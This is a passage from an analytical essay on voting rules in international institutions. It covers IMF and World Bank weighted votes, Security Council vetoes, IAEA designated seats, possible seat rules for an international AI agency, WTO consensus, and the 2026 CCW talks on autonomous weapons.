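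Stone's later study, *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), used the Fund's database for monitoring its loan agreements, covering 1992 to 2002, to measure how many policy areas the conditions included. American influence narrowed the conditions, but only for borrowers that mattered to the United States and were also vulnerable enough to call on its help. In ordinary cases the Fund's staff had wide discretion and adapted the conditions to local circumstances. This supports Stone's view that the leading state intervenes only when it has a lot at stake, whereas a state that controlled lending through its votes would have no reason to be so selective.

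Friendship with the United States is hard to separate from other influences on a loan, such as the quality of a government's economic policy. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland therefore studied the two-year temporary seats on the UN Security Council, which give countries political importance but are gained and lost for reasons unrelated to the economy. In *Global Horse Trading* (2009), they examined 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that a country was more likely to be in an IMF programme while it had a seat. In *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), they examined up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008 and found that Council members received about 30 percent fewer conditions.

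The design is good because it compares the same country on and off the Security Council, though a government may seek a seat when it expects to need allies. The number of conditions is also a poor measure of how hard they are to meet, since one demand to devalue the currency may hurt more than several demands for reports. The result also doesn't show which shareholders arranged the favour. The mechanism is visible in at least one case, which Malis and colleagues take from the 2015 article. Zimbabwe reversed its position on Iraq in the Council in 1992 after facing the threat of new IMF loan conditions.

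In *The Global Democratic Deficit*, Druschke and Nievas (2026) call a developing country aligned with the G-7 if it is in the top quarter by number of recent cooperation agreements with the G-7. They find that these countries received 67 percent of IMF lending, although they had only 6 percent of the developing world's population and 3 percent of its GDP. In the UN system, countries aligned with the permanent members of the Security Council received about 20 percent of funds.

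The gap is wide, but a few very large loans can dominate any total of IMF lending. In the year to April 2025, Argentina received 37 percent of what the Fund paid out and Ukraine 14 percent. The comparison with the UN also uses a different set of patrons, and UN agencies mostly do work other than rescuing governments from payments crises. Druschke and Nievas advise reading the results as systematic patterns rather than strict proof of cause.

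Argentina's own votes, 0.66 percent of the total, do little to explain why the IMF agreed to lend it $20 billion in spring 2025. The Fund did so at the urging of the United States, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions*. The same analysis describes American influence over the Fund's appointments and programme of work. The Fund gave its second-highest post to the former chief of staff of US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and it folded its climate and gender units into a broader department after Bessent had complained of "mission creep". None of these decisions involved an 85 percent vote, but the United States had withdrawn from 66 other international bodies, so the Fund's management had good reason to worry about losing its largest shareholder.

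### When expert staff make votes worth less

Malis and colleagues model how a powerful state's votes and an institution's staff affect each other. The model has a dominant state, a group of other contributors, and a secretariat that recommends projects. The contributors want projects that promote development. The dominant state also gains political benefits from some projects, such as help for an ally. The secretariat wants only to get as many projects approved as possible.

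When the staff have little expertise, their favourable report alone does not convince the contributors. The secretariat also needs the dominant state's support, so it recommends some weak projects because that state likes them. When the staff have a lot of expertise, the contributors trust their reports and approve good projects whatever the dominant state thinks. The dominant state's votes then lose value, and if the staff are expert enough, it may prefer to leave. Malis and colleagues conclude that staff expertise has to stay within limits if every member is to remain.

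The model also implies that contributors can be better off giving up some votes. If the dominant state has too few votes, the secretariat can become reluctant to propose projects, and the contributors lose good projects as well as bad ones.

These results depend on strong assumptions. In the main version, the dominant state cares nothing about development and the secretariat has no convictions of its own. The model covers routine project approvals, not decisions that need 85 percent of the vote. Still, it gives a reason why the same share of votes can give a state more influence in one institution than in another, and why a powerful state might try to keep an institution's experts weak.

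### Why the founders weighted votes here and not in trade

In the 1940s the United States and its allies designed weighted votes for the IMF and the World Bank but equal votes for the International Trade Organization, a planned sister body that was never created. Kaya (2015), in *Power And Global Economic Institutions*, asks why. The same states dominated all three negotiations, so the distribution of power cannot explain the difference by itself. The idea that a wise leader restrains itself cannot explain it either, because it does not show why the United States would restrain itself in trade but not in finance.

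Kaya argues that how far economic power turns into formal power depends on the institution, partly on what the dominant states think it is for and partly on how its members fund it. The IMF needs a pool of money to lend, whereas a trade organisation mostly needs its members to exchange promises about their own tariffs, and a large country doesn't need extra votes to refuse to lower a tariff.

Rich countries pay most of the UN's regular budget but have one vote each in the General Assembly, so funding alone does not explain why the IMF weights votes. The UN spends its members' contributions, while the IMF lends its members' money and owes it back to them. The case for weighting rests on this difference. The largest contributors stand to lose most if borrowers fail to repay. Many members may need a loan one day and few will ever supply much of the money, so under equal voting the likely borrowers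 could vote themselves large loans on easy terms. The contributors would then stop contributing, which would also hurt the borrowers.

Critics reply that borrowers bear the conditions. A government may have to cut spending or end a fuel subsidy to get its loan, which affects its citizens immediately. The contributors' risk is small by comparison, because governments usually repay the IMF before their other creditors. Druschke and Nievas add that democracies give each citizen one vote regardless of how much tax they pay. They also calculate that 1 percent of the IMF's votes costs the poorest fifth of countries about 26 times as much, relative to GDP, as the richest fifth. This burden is real, although "cost" is a slightly misleading word because a country cannot buy more votes whenever it likes.

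The comparison with democracy does not necessarily support giving each state one vote, because Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, would then have the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion. A more modest change would be to require a double majority, of members as well as of weighted votes, as the IMF already does for amendments. If members extended this rule to lending policy, contributors and borrowers would each need the other's agreement, but the contributors have enough votes to block the extension.

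### The World Bank

The World Bank lends for development and weights its votes much as the IMF does. The United States has 16.97 percent of the capital and 16.05 percent of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development. It has only 9.56 percent of the votes in the arm that serves the poorest countries, according to the World Bank's *United States*. In 1989 members of the main arm raised the majority needed to amend its charter from 80 to 85 percent, which preserved the American veto as the US share fell below 20 percent. Kaya finds that Brazil, China and India gained less formal power at the Bank than at the IMF in the 2008 to 2010 reforms, although the two institutions have largely the same members.

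By custom the Bank's president is a US citizen, although Kristalina Georgieva, a Bulgarian, filled in for about two months in 2019. The current president, Ajay Banga, is a US citizen born in India. The directors choose the president by majority, and the United States has only 16 percent of the votes, so it has relied on European support. It has in turn supported a European to head the IMF, where every managing director has come from Europe. In 2012 several African governments backed Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, Nigeria's finance minister and a former managing director of the Bank. The directors interviewed her but appointed Jim Yong Kim, the American nominee.

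## Reserved seats and vetoes: the Security Council and the IAEA

The IMF ranks its members by voting share, which can rise or fall by a fraction of a percent. In the UN Security Council and the governing body of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), every member has one vote, but only some states are sure of a seat or can block decisions. The UN Charter names five states as permanent members of the Security Council. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that governments do not divert it to weapons. Its statute now names no states, but it reserves seats on the Board of Governors for those most advanced in atomic technology.

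### Five states by name

Under Article 23 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and they cannot serve consecutive terms. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, which can include trade sanctions.

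Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each Security Council member one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto. A sanctions proposal with fourteen votes in favour fails if France casts the one vote against, but passes if an elected member does. The veto is formal authority because this difference comes entirely from the rule.

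The Charter limits the veto in one respect. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, though not when it votes on sanctions or force. The Council has added a second limit in practice, which is that a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, although the Charter's phrase "concurring votes" might seem to require a yes. The International Court of Justice accepted this reading in 1971.

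Even if the five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four elected members, and any seven members can defeat a proposal by withholding their votes. Until 1965 the Council had eleven members and a proposal needed seven votes, so the five needed only two elected members. A United Nations note on amendments to the Charter records the change from seven votes to nine, which left the veto unchanged.

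Article 108 of the UN Charter protects the veto. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of the General Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members. Each of the five can therefore block any amendment that would remove its seat, restrict its veto or give a veto to another country. Unlike the American veto at the IMF, which the United States could in principle lose if its share of votes fell below 15 percent, the Security Council veto does not depend on a voting share.

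The five do not always use this protection. When the Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Council, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five had ratified the amendment within two years. Refusing would have offended the many newly independent states that wanted the seats, and the five gave up little by accepting because they kept their vetoes.

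### A privilege in return for staying in

During the Second World War, the American, British and Soviet governments' first plans for the peace were cruder than the Security Council. Morris, in *From ‘Peace by Dictation’ to International Organisation*, describes how Roosevelt at first wanted the great powers to dictate the peace, without a formal organisation to constrain them. By 1944 the three governments believed, to varying degrees, that superior force and agreement among themselves would not be enough. They also needed other states to recognise their leadership, so they accepted an organisation that included those states.

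The other states saw the plan at the San Francisco conference in 1945, and many disliked it. Bisley (2012), in *Great Powers in the Changing International Order*, describes two complaints. Some delegates objected to naming the leading states permanently, because the distribution of power was bound to change. The sharper dispute was over the veto, which a group led by the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, wanted to limit. Australia proposed removing the veto from decisions on peaceful settlement but keeping it for sanctions and force. The committee rejected this by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

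Evatt's side had the stronger case on sovereign equality, but the great powers could do without an agreement more easily than the smaller states could. A senior American delegate tore up a draft of the Charter in front of the conference to make this point. The US Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, and Bisley thinks it would also have rejected the Charter without the veto. The smaller states accepted this privilege for the five great powers in return for those powers' membership and help in keeping order.

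The number of abstentions suggests that many delegations wanted neither to endorse the veto nor to risk the organisation over it. The settlement is close to what Stone's theory would predict, since the states with the best outside options got control over the questions they cared about most. It also fits Simpson's account of legalised hegemony, because it turned superior strength into a legal right. Morris's evidence complicates both explanations a little. The great powers gave up their first plan before the small states could vote on it, because they expected dictating terms to work badly.

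The bargain gives the great powers privileges but cannot enforce the responsibilities that go with them. Permanent seats and vetoes belong to named states, whether or not those states do anything for international order. In February 2022 eleven members of the Council supported a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine and three abstained, but Russia cast the only vote against, which vetoed it. Defenders of the veto can answer that an organisation able to outvote Russia on such a matter would probably not have Russia in it, or would be at war with it. Bisley doubts that this answer still works. He observes that the veto's defenders have hardly changed their case since 1945, although the Council has rarely worked as intended, and argues that the conditions that allowed great powers to manage international order disappeared more than a century ago.

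### What a temporary vote is worth

A permanent member that wants the Council to act needs votes from some of the ten elected members. Those votes are formally equal to its own, and there is good evidence that paying for them helps to secure them.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), by Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, compares the aid each country received in its years on the Council with its aid in other years, using records of American aid from 1946 to 2001 and of UN aid from 1960. The comparison allows for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. A seat raised American aid by 59 percent and UN aid by 8 percent, which for a typical developing country meant about $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from the UN.

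Kuziemko and Werker checked whether the extra aid followed the value of a Council vote, because active diplomats might be good both at winning elections and at getting money. To measure that value, they ranked years by how often the *New York Times* reported on the Council. In the years with the most coverage, the extra aid was about $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN. It appeared around the time a country was elected to the Council and disappeared when the term ended, which a general talent for diplomacy would not explain. Most of the UN increase came through the children's fund, UNICEF, whose heads in those decades were all American.

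The study shows that having a vote brought countries money, but not how many votes the money changed. Some recipients may have supported the United States anyway. A separate episode from 1990 suggests that governments understood that aid could depend on their votes. After Yemen voted against authorising force to expel Iraq from Kuwait, an American diplomat told its ambassador that this would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and the United States cut off aid to Yemen. Council members also receive IMF loans on easier terms. Together, these findings mean that an equal vote can bring a small state real benefits and still add to a large state's influence.

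### Rank by criterion at the IAEA

The IAEA's statute bases the agency on "the sovereign equality of all its members", the same phrase as in the Charter. All members attend an annual General Conference and have one vote each. The 35-member Board of Governors makes most decisions on the agency's work. It approves inspection agreements and, subject to the Conference's approval, chooses the Director General. The Conference can send a budget back to the Board but cannot write its own.

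Under Article VI of the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten member states it considers "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and producing raw materials such as uranium counts towards this. For each of the statute's eight world areas that has none of the ten, the Board adds that area's most advanced member. This currently produces 13 designated seats, which last one year and which the Board can renew indefinitely. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by area for two years, and they cannot be re-elected immediately.

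Every governor has one vote, a simple majority settles most questions, and nobody has a veto. A designated member's higher status therefore lies in always having a seat on the board, while most other members rotate.

The Conference elected eleven members in September 2025, whom Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* (2025) lists, and eleven more in September 2026, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026). Together they hold the elected seats for 2026–27:

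| Area | Elected members |
|---|---|
| Latin America | Brazil, Chile, Honduras, Mexico, Peru |
| Western Europe | Belgium, Greece, Portugal, Sweden |
| Africa | Angola, Niger, Nigeria, Togo |
| Eastern Europe | Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia |
| Middle East and South Asia | Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Malaysia, New Zealand |
| Far East | Philippines |

North America has no elected seat and hardly needs one, since Canada and the United States are both regularly designated. For 2025–26 the other designated members were Australia, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Brazil has since moved to an elected seat, and Latin America's designated seat has presumably gone to Argentina, since the two countries have long taken turns. The arrangement is sensible diplomacy, but the turns are unlikely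 to match changes in which country is more advanced in nuclear technology.

### Who wrote the criterion

*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) reconstructs the negotiation of these rules from the agency's archives. Twelve states drafted the statute in Washington in 1956. When the first Board met the following year, eleven of them had designated seats. The twelfth, Belgium, was one of four uranium producers named in the original text to take turns in two further seats. The drafting states could therefore see whom the criterion would favour, even though it was neutral in form.

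The Danish government feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status", and the Egyptian government wanted any country claiming superiority in atomic energy to prove it. India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create a new colonial situation. India had proposed dividing the world into eight areas, and under that scheme it received South Asia's designated seat on the first Board.

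Under the original rules, states without a designated seat could easily end up with no seat at all. Some governments believed they had an unwritten understanding that Africa and the Middle East, then a single area, would get two elected seats. The Conference gave the area one in 1957 and elected no African state in 1961 or 1962. Britain suggested inviting two African countries to take part without a vote, which several governors called second-class membership. Ghana and Tunisia attended on those terms. An amendment that came into force in 1963 guaranteed the area three elected seats.

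### A named state and a measured one

A state with a named seat keeps it no matter how weak it becomes. The government of the Republic of China lost the mainland in 1949 but kept China's permanent seat from Taiwan until 1971, when the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing instead. Japan and Germany each pay more of the UN's regular budget than Britain or France does, but neither has a permanent seat.

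A criterion ought to do better, because a state that overtakes the others should qualify without a treaty amendment. The IAEA's experience only partly supports this. Mayhew found that when the People's Republic of China joined in 1984, the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend a designated seat for it. But this took an amendment that raised the number of most advanced members from nine to ten, so no member had to give up a seat.

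Declining states seldom lose their places either. Of the twelve states with designated seats in 1973, all but Italy had them again in 2025–26, if Russia counts as the Soviet Union's successor. Germany kept its seat after closing its last nuclear power station in 2023, while South Korea, which runs more than twenty reactors and exports them, had to rely on elections. Germany's seat can fairly be defended because nuclear technology includes more than electricity, and Germany still enriches uranium and has strong research institutes. But the word "advanced" leaves a lot to the judgment of the sitting governors, who apply it.

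Governments have tried to remove this discretion. In 1982 Spain proposed giving designated seats to the states with the largest nuclear generating capacity, as verified by the agency. In 1988 a working group tested six possible measures, including population, research capability and financial contribution, and concluded that relying on any one of them was futile. In the 1990s an expert group found a fair amount of support for a list of indicators but could not agree on how to weight them, which was difficult because any choice of weights would favor some countries over others.

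In 1969 Pakistan argued that if the IAEA had to have permanent seats, only the states with nuclear weapons could claim them. This would have copied the Security Council's ranking of states, and it found little support. The United States remarked in the same debate that the agency already had "11 de facto permanent members".

The Board's discretion can also work against an incumbent. In 1977, because of apartheid, the Board designated Egypt for Africa's seat instead of South Africa, even though South Africa had the more developed nuclear industry. South Africa returned in the 1990s. The Security Council's members could not have replaced one of the five permanent members in this way.

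The designated members have no counterpart to Article 108. Two-thirds of the General Conference can approve an amendment to the statute, and it takes effect when two-thirds of the member states accept it. In practice the second step has protected the existing Board quite well. In 1999 the Conference agreed to enlarge the Board to 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected seats, but by 2025 only 68 of the 120 states needed had accepted the change. Mayhew reports that acceptances rose by eight between 2017 and 2025. The number needed also rises as new members join. allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) puts the membership at 182, which makes the number needed 122. At the 2017–2025 rate, the amendment would take more than 50 years to come into force.

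Meanwhile the share of member states with a seat on the Board has halved, from 38 percent in 1957 (23 of about 60) to 19 percent now.

Some states cannot stand for election, because they belong to none of the eight areas and no area group has to admit them. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried for more than thirty years to join one. In 2023 the Conference adopted a resolution on restoring the sovereign equality of members, by 99 votes to 2 with 16 abstentions, but it could only encourage the groups to be flexible. In 2025 Kazakhstan threatened to stand against the Philippines for the Far East's seat, and the group then let it in. Twelve states still belonged to no area group in 2026. The area groups, some of them made up largely of developing countries, created this barrier, not the designated members. The dispute over which group should take Israel has made a general solution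 harder.

### A class that still has to win votes

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets rules for air travel, elects its Council but has criteria for which states must be represented. Under Article 50 of its founding convention, the Assembly of all members elects the 36-member Council every three years and must give adequate representation to three classes of states: those "of chief importance in air transport", those that contribute most to facilities for air navigation, and those whose inclusion ensures that every major region has a place.

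A state can belong to the first class of candidates for the ICAO Council on any measure of traffic or territory and still lose the election. Russia lost its seat in October 2022, after decades on the Council, and failed to regain it in September 2025. Many governments objected to its invasion of Ukraine and to its airlines' keeping foreign-owned aircraft after sanctions.

Russia's position after it invaded Ukraine allows a comparison of the three institutions. It kept its permanent seat and veto at the Security Council, because removing them would have required its own consent. It also kept its designated seat at the IAEA, where a majority of governors could have refused it, despite its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station. At ICAO it needed the votes of the whole membership in a secret ballot and lost. The stakes differed, and governments probably want Russia to take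 part more when the subject is nuclear material than when it is airports. Still, the order is what the rules would lead one to expect, since a state's rank is safest when the treaty names it, less safe when its peers apply a criterion, and least safe when all members vote.

### Seats in an international AI agency

Proposals for an international AI agency often use the IAEA as a model. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that any project above a certain capability or computing threshold should answer to an agency that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), compared four kinds of institution, from a scientific commission to a joint research project. Both works cover what the institution would do, but neither sets out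 who would sit on its board or how votes would count, the questions governments found hardest in 1956.

In *Lit review of some international organisations*, a note on voting rules from the research organisation Forethought, rosehadshar (2026) tentatively judges that weighted voting could work for a joint AI project among Western allies, though it may be acceptable only where members contribute a lot of money. The author calls the note rough and drew heavily on conversations with language models, so this is only a suggestion. Such a project would also leave out China.

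Computing power is the obvious candidate for an AI criterion, since advanced models need a lot of it and data centres are hard to hide. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in their dataset in March 2025, and China about 15 percent. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's capacity, and Chinese machines are especially hard to count, but the two countries' lead over everyone else is too large for these gaps to explain. A rule for the top two states by this measure would name the United States and China.

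Other reasonable measures would produce a different list of states. If the criterion were the ability to make advanced chips, Taiwan would be near the top, although it is not a UN member, and the Netherlands would qualify because it makes the machines that print them. If the criterion were computing power by location, a Gulf state could rank higher by hosting data centres that American companies own and control.

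The number of reserved seats would matter as much as the measure. Under the IAEA's formula of ten leading states plus one for any missing area, the United States and China would be two members among ten or more, with one vote each. States with perhaps 1 percent of the world's computing power would have the same rank. A threshold of 10 percent would admit only the United States and China, and the negotiators would know this when they chose it. Such a rule would amount to naming the two states, except that a third could qualify later and either of the two could in theory drop out, provided that someone else measured the shares.

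## Decision by consensus: the WTO and the talks on autonomous weapons

In an institution that works by consensus, every member has the kind of veto that the UN Charter gives only to the five permanent members of the Security Council. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members and administers the rules of world trade, works this way. So does the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which select targets without human intervention.

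### What counts as consensus

Under the WTO's founding agreement, a body has decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. Silence counts as consent, and so does absence. Unanimity is stricter, because every member has to say yes. Under majority rule, objections do not matter as long as enough members vote in favour. The difference is easy to see in a body of 128 members:

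| Rule | 50 in favour, 78 silent or absent | 127 in favour, 1 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Passes | Fails |
| Unanimity of all members | Fails | Fails |
| Majority of all members | Fails | Passes |

Consensus is therefore easy to reach when most members are indifferent, but one member with a strong objection can make it very hard. It also favours governments that can afford to attend meetings, because members must be present to object. Some of the WTO's smallest members have no permanent mission in Geneva, where it meets.

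A veto can only preserve the status quo, so giving one to every country favours those that do better without a decision, such as a poor country defending its tariffs or a military power defending its freedom to build weapons.

### How the Uruguay Round closed

A strong state may also be able to change what happens if there is no decision. The best-known case, which the American trade law scholar Richard Steinberg describes in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), concerns the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. The GATT gave each member one vote and allowed majority decisions, but from about 1959 its members settled nearly all new rules by consensus.

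Members negotiated these rules in long rounds. In the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, they wrote separate codes on matters such as subsidies, and each government chose which to sign. Most developing countries signed few of them and kept their rights under the GATT. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, the United States and the European Community (the forerunner of the EU) wanted everyone to accept new rules on patents and on trade in services. Many developing countries opposed these rules and could have blocked any attempt to add them to the GATT.

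The United States and the Community avoided the problem by leaving the GATT as it was and replacing it:

1. Negotiators put nearly all the new agreements into one package, which a government had to accept or refuse as a whole. They created the WTO to administer it.
2. The United States and the Community joined the WTO, whose rules included an updated copy of the GATT.
3. They then withdrew from the original GATT, which ended their duty under it to give the other members their lowest tariffs.

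A country that refused the package would have kept its seat in the old GATT and its veto over any change to it, but it would have had no guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. By moving to a new treaty, the United States and the European Community left any country that stayed behind worse off without changing anyone's formal rights.

Steinberg argues that trade rounds usually start with bargaining in which members respect procedural equality, so that the agenda has something for everybody, and end with bargaining based on market size. In between, the Americans and Europeans tended to agree on a draft and then show it to gradually larger groups of countries. By the time the full membership saw the text, a small country could object only by endangering the whole package. He calls the result "invisible weighting".

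Powerful states could have demanded weighted votes, as they did at the IMF, but Steinberg argues that they accept consensus because it is useful to them. Since any member may object, each has a reason to reveal what it can and cannot accept, and the drafters learn how far they can go. The result also looks more legitimate than one imposed through votes weighted by market share.

The package did offer developing countries some gains. Rich countries agreed to phase out their quotas on clothing and textiles over ten years and accepted some limits on farm subsidies. But Michael Finger and Philip Schuler of the World Bank estimated in 2000 that carrying out the package's rules on customs valuation, food safety and patents could cost a developing country about $150 million, more than a year's development budget for many of the poorest.

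Several developing countries were already opening their economies and might have joined the WTO on the same terms without the withdrawal, so the signatures alone do not show that governments signed under pressure. The method worked only because the United States and the Community agreed with each other and no third market was large enough to make up for losing theirs. In the next round, which began in Doha in 2001, Brazil, India and later China resisted the terms on offer. They had the same veto that members had in the 1990s but better alternatives if the talks failed, and members never concluded the round as a whole.

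### The court that one member emptied

The WTO's Appellate Body was a standing court that heard appeals in trade disputes. All WTO members appointed its seven judges by consensus, for four-year terms. In 2016 the United States opposed the reappointment of one judge, and from 2017 it refused to let any selection begin. In December 2019 the court fell below the three judges it needed to hear an appeal, and the last judge's term ended in November 2020. A proposal to fill the seats had the support of 130 members, but by early 2025 the United States had rejected it more than 80 times. It continued to refuse through 2025, and all seven seats remained empty.

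American officials under presidents of both parties complained that the WTO's appeal judges had invented obligations that governments never accepted, especially on duties against unfairly cheap imports. Some other members agreed with parts of this complaint but wanted to deal with it while the court kept working.

Any WTO member has the right to block the appointment of judges, as the United States did. In November 2007 Taiwan objected to a group of four new judges because one came from China, but it withdrew the objection about a week later and the appointments went ahead. The comparison is imperfect, since Taiwan objected to one person and the United States to the whole court. Still, it is hard to imagine Taiwan or Paraguay holding out for years against 130 governments, many of which could take away trade preferences or political support.

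While the appeals court has no judges, a government that loses a WTO case can block the ruling by appealing it. Under the old GATT, the losing side could block a ruling without appealing. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But a ruling under appeal cannot take effect until the appeal ends, and no appeal can end without judges. Indonesia appealed in December 2022, after the EU won a case against its ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did the same the following month, after losing several cases over its steel and aluminium tariffs.

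By blocking the appointments, the United States in effect gave every member back its veto over rulings. Members formally have the same veto, but its consequences are unequal, because a small exporter that wins a case against a country with a large market has few other ways to make it comply. In 2020 the EU and other members set up a substitute that sends their appeals to arbitrators. More than 50 members have joined, counting each EU country, including China but not the United States.

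The WTO agreement allows a majority vote when consensus fails, and some trade lawyers argue that members could have used it to appoint judges. Their argument is legally doubtful because a separate rule requires consensus for decisions on disputes. Even if a vote were lawful, appointing judges over American objections might have driven the United States out of the WTO.

### The proposal in Geneva

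The parties to the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Once someone activates them, these weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible agreement. The text was weaker than earlier drafts. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

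The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries wanted it to start negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. An Irish-led group had proposed 25 days of talks over three sessions in 2027 to produce a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting. The United States wanted any negotiations to take five years, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

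The conference stalled before noon on its first day when Russia objected to letting observers, including the EU and campaign groups, take part in the debate, as The Straits Times reported in *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The objection could stop the proceedings because the agenda also needed consensus. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, moved the talks into closed informal sessions, where they stayed for much of the week. The parties never carried out the formal review of the convention they had come to conduct.

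Russia could do this because a consensus body must agree by consensus on its procedure as well as its results. A member that does not want to be seen rejecting a popular proposal can use up the time for debating it with a dispute over procedure, even one as minor as the speaking order.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed how the proposal changed during the week. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments of motive need some caution, but his record of the wording is unusually detailed:

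| Time | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, its legal force undecided |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

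A clear majority had supported the first version. Its members made each change to try to find wording that nobody would object to, and they made nearly all the concessions. They could not pass the proposal over an objection, so their numbers helped them only to the extent that the objectors minded being outnumbered.

Under the text the conference adopted, the experts will work by consensus on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and then recommend its legal form. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* quotes Thöni as saying that the parties will decide at the end whether the instrument is binding, non-binding or a mixture. He and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, both called the agreement a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

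Both reactions are reasonable. The CCW's parties had never before agreed to draw up an instrument on these weapons, and they set a short deadline. But a state that opposes binding rules gave up nothing in 2026 and can object again in 2028.

### Who was against it?

Reports of the conference disagree about who was responsible for the weak outcome. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told the *Guardian* that the Russians had deliberately dragged out the talks and had not acted in good faith, while the Americans had looked for a statement everyone could accept. Løvold names the United States alongside Russia in his title and describes both as chipping away at the text. *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, attributes the outcome to Russia's opposition but names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding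 rules, which around 100 countries favour.

In HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, one diplomat told AFP that only a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations, while Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, insisted that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because several states opposed binding rules, but there is strong evidence that Russia led the obstruction of the meeting itself.

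Meyer's suspicion is plausible because one objection is enough to prevent consensus. Once Russia had made it clear that it would object, other opponents did not need to. They could stay quiet, or even appear helpful, and still get the result they wanted. No one can tell from the outcome whether Russia was alone or had silent supporters. The United States had voted a month earlier against a UN resolution calling for negotiations, which suggests that it would have resisted a strong mandate even if Russia had given way, though whether it would have blocked one alone is a guess.

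The positions of France and Germany are also unclear. The *Guardian*'s report of 6 November, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, lists them among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate. Its report after the conference, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that opposed a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. France was seeking support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, which a reporter could describe as either position.

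China's position was ambiguous too. According to RBC-Ukraine, China and Iran were among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Yet both had abstained in October on the resolution calling for negotiations, and a French researcher told The Straits Times that China maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". A state risks little by saying it is open to a protocol that another state is certain to block. But China may be sincere, since a ban on a narrow class of weapons might not affect its own programmes.

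Each party to the CCW chooses which protocols to accept, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate a new protocol and then declined to join. Their resistance suggests they expected a protocol to affect them anyway, perhaps by making the weapons harder to sell, share with allies or defend in public. Blocking also keeps the subject in a forum where they can block again. Campaigners made this accusation in 2023, when the parties gave the experts a mandate lasting until 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* argued that so long a mandate was meant to stop the UN General Assembly from taking up the issue effectively.

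### Votes the objectors lost

In the General Assembly the same states can object as much as they like and still lose. In December 2025 it held three recorded votes on military AI, with results given in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*:

| Subject | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
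| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | The same five and Belarus |
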